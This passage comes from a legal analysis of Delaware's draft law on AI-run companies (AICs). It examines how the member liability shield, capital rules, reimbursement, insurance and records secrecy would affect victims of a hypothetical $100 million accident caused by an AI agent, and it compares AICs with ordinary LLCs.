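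The holding company might also dissolve the AIC the day after the accident. Under Section 81-604, a member owes no more on claims against a dissolved AIC than the assets the member received after the dissolution, which could be nothing. Victims would argue that the duty to contribute arose before the dissolution, and that the right to collect the $96 million was already one of the AIC's assets.

The two readings also create different incentives. The holding company would pay for the $400,000 precaution under the victims' reading but not under its own.

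Victims would have another argument if the harm built up over several days. The protection against instrumentality and agency claims depends on the AIC's capital at the time of each act. Even if the capital test ignores future accidents, the example company fails it once it owes $4 million. If its agent took $30 million on Monday and another $70 million by Thursday, the AIC was undercapitalized for nearly all of that time. The holding company might reply that the relevant act was releasing the agent, which happened while the AIC still had enough capital.

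### Payouts, reimbursement and insurance

Under section 81-407, an AIC may not pay its member anything that would leave it undercapitalized. On the expected-value approach, the example company could pay out just under $2 million of its $5 million. Section 81-408 requires a member that knowingly takes more than allowed to return the excess.

Victims may find this rule hard to use. The member owes the money to the AIC, and under section 81-702 only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so the holding company, as the member, would have to sue itself. The draft expressly lets creditors enforce unpaid contributions, but it has no similar rule for excessive payouts. Victims would probably need a bankruptcy trustee or a court-appointed receiver to recover the money, or would have to argue that the payout created a new duty to contribute.

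Section 81-704 could also put the member in competition with victims for the AIC's money. It requires the AIC to reimburse a member for liabilities incurred as a member, unless they arise from a breach of the payout limit or of the member's duties of loyalty and care. Suppose the holding company has only $20 million and pays all of it to victims because it should have known that the AIC was acting outside its purpose. If reimbursement is due, the holding company could claim $20 million from the AIC alongside the victims, who are still owed $80 million. It would receive $1 million of the AIC's $5 million.

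Read literally, the clause might also let a holding company that had contributed $96 million ask for the money back. A court would surely refuse, but the drafters could remove the problem by excluding contributions from reimbursement.

The same section allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. A company with a $100 million policy and $1.1 million in cash could protect strangers far better than one with $5 million and no insurance. The draft does not specify whether insurance would count toward adequate capital. Insurers may need to write new kinds of policies. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes AICs as an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers, since an AIC's manager is software.

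### A member with no money

The victims' right to demand $96 million is worth only what the member can pay, and the investor doesn't have to keep the $200 million in the company that becomes the member. Only companies can apply during the trial period, so the investor could not be the member personally. At least one more layer of limited liability would therefore always protect the investor's own money.

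The draft does guard against a member without assets by requiring an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalized and that its AIC will be too. But the definition of adequate capital refers only to AICs, so the committee would have to adapt it. Suppose the committee counts the holding company's possible $96 million contribution at its expected value of $1.92 million and applies the same $1 million minimum. A holding company with $3 million in cash would meet the requirement. After the accident, victims could collect that $3 million and the AIC's $5 million, leaving $92 million unpaid.

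The holding company might not keep even that much. It has to prove its capital when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to stay capitalized for the rest of the trial. The committee could add that requirement, or require the holding company's owner to guarantee the contribution. Otherwise, victims would depend on voidable transfer law and the usual limits on company payouts to owners.

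A founder might also be able to remove the human owner. An AIC cannot be another AIC's member, so two AICs cannot own each other. But the draft doesn't clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware LLC, and such an LLC can be an AIC's member. A founder could set up the LLC, have it form the AIC, make the AIC a member of the LLC, and then withdraw from the LLC. Each company would still have an owner, so the AIC would not have to dissolve. If the AIC was the LLC's only asset, the LLC's duty to add capital would be worthless. The committee could refuse this structure if it knew about it, but the draft doesn't expressly require that a human ultimately own the AIC.

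### Strangers and secret records

The trial protects an AIC's business partners better than people the AIC might injure by accident. An AIC may test its product only with "counterparties", which must be companies or other organizations. Before dealing with them, it must disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and that the law limits the member's liability. An organization that dislikes these terms can refuse to deal with the AIC.

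The people whose bank accounts the agent empties receive no such disclosure. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, but the draft tells the committee deciding on an application to make sure that the plan protects counterparties if the test fails. That instruction does not mention anyone else. Accidents in healthcare and chemicals, two of the fields CoastTV says the 2025 program was meant to cover, can also hurt people who have no contract with the company.

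Exemptions may also make it harder to prove negligence. A victim can often support a claim by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule. If the committee had waived that rule, the victim would have to show carelessness by other means. Under the draft, however, participants are "not immune from civil damages" and must obey consumer protection law. Although a victim might argue otherwise, these provisions seem unlikely to override the member's shield, because the disclosures to counterparties expressly mention it.

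Under the draft, records that participants give the state are exempt from public-records requests, although Governor Matt Meyer promised in Delaware News that the program would prioritize transparency and public trust. Officials may share the records with other agencies or a grand jury, but the draft gives injured people no right to see them. A victim who sues can still demand documents from the AIC and its member, but someone still deciding whether to sue may not be able to find out whether the agent has caused similar harm before.

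The record-retention rules could also leave late claimants without evidence. A participant must keep its records for only two years after it leaves the trial, while some claimants have three years to sue after the AIC publishes notice that it has dissolved. The notice must appear only once, in a Delaware newspaper, which someone injured in California is unlikely to read.

### The sponsors and their critics

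In a 2026 Fortune op-ed, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibiting AI-run companies would probably fail. They would rather give an autonomous system a legal form, so that its conduct is visible and people can hold a definite defendant liable for damages. They compare the AIC with the public benefit corporation and other business forms that many people at first opposed and later adopted.

Their argument is persuasive when the alternative to an AIC is an anonymous program or a memberless LLC, but weaker when it is an ordinary company, which victims can already sue. Callahan told a June meeting that nobody is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong, and gave the example of Morgan Stanley letting agents use its trading platforms. But someone injured by the bank's own agent could sue the bank, which is rich and easy to identify. An AIC helps victims most when a business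 has little money and its owner is hard to find.

Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that a new kind of company would benefit the state's revenue. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. An AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so the tax would raise only $10 million even from 10,000 AICs. The influence of people who would run or profit from the program is a more serious concern. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the program, presented the plan jointly with the founder of the company building it. As secretary of state, she would also set the minimum capital.

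Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would give its owners the liability protection they expect. The draft law offers several grounds for that doubt, including the open-ended duty to add capital and the member's liability for its own conduct. Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

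Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite concern from Lipton's. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. Both concerns are reasonable, because the shield is very strong under the holding company's reading of the draft and almost useless under the victims' reading.

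On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the AIC, including any safety assessments and details of industry involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. The title of his press release refers to the "Potential for Harm" and a "Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office told the news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply is publicly known. Democrats won the House in November, so Comer will lose the chairmanship in January, and it is uncertain whether the investigation will continue.

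### The same agent in an ordinary LLC

An AI agent can already run a business without the new law. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna has chosen stock, set prices and hired staff since April. The owner of the example company could likewise keep it as an ordinary Delaware LLC and let its agent run it.

The table compares what victims of the $100 million accident would collect. It assumes a minimum capital of $1 million, counts the risk at its expected value for one year, and leaves out claims based on anyone's own negligence.

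| Structure | What happens in court | Victims collect | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with $50,000 | No veil piercing | $50,000 | $99.95 million |
| LLC with $5 million | No veil piercing | $5 million | $95 million |
| LLC with $5 million, rich owner | Court pierces the veil | $100 million | Nothing |
| AIC with just over $3 million | Court accepts the member's reading | $3 million | $97 million |
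| AIC with $5 million | Court accepts the member's reading | $5 million | $95 million |
| AIC with $5 million, member with $3 million | Court accepts the victims' reading | $8 million | $92 million |
| AIC with $5 million, member with $200 million | Court accepts the victims' reading | $100 million | Nothing |

Victims would usually be better off with an AIC than with an ordinary LLC. An AIC would have to hold some cash, while an ordinary LLC does not. Victims would also have an argument for making the AIC's member pay, even if the AIC had kept proper accounts. If the member is rich and that argument has a 10 percent chance of success, it adds $9.5 million to the victims' expected recovery.

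An ordinary LLC would be better for victims than an AIC if its owner had spent the company's money on personal expenses, because a court might then pierce the veil and hold the owner liable. If the same owner always left just over $3 million in an AIC, section 81-303 could block veil piercing unless the owner had committed fraud or another exception applied. An ordinary LLC may also be better when harm takes years to appear. An LLC that closes must plan for unknown claims that may arise over the next ten years, while an AIC can cut off most such claims three years after publishing its notice.

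Owners would decide whether to use the AIC, and the people their companies might injure would have no say. An LLC already gives an owner with clean accounts limited liability, without requiring minimum capital or later contributions. The AIC would appeal mainly to companies that want exemptions from state rules or fear that a court would treat the business as their instrument or agent. The owner of a $50,000 LLC would have little reason to switch, so the people that company might injure would gain nothing from the new law unless Delaware required such businesses to use the AIC.
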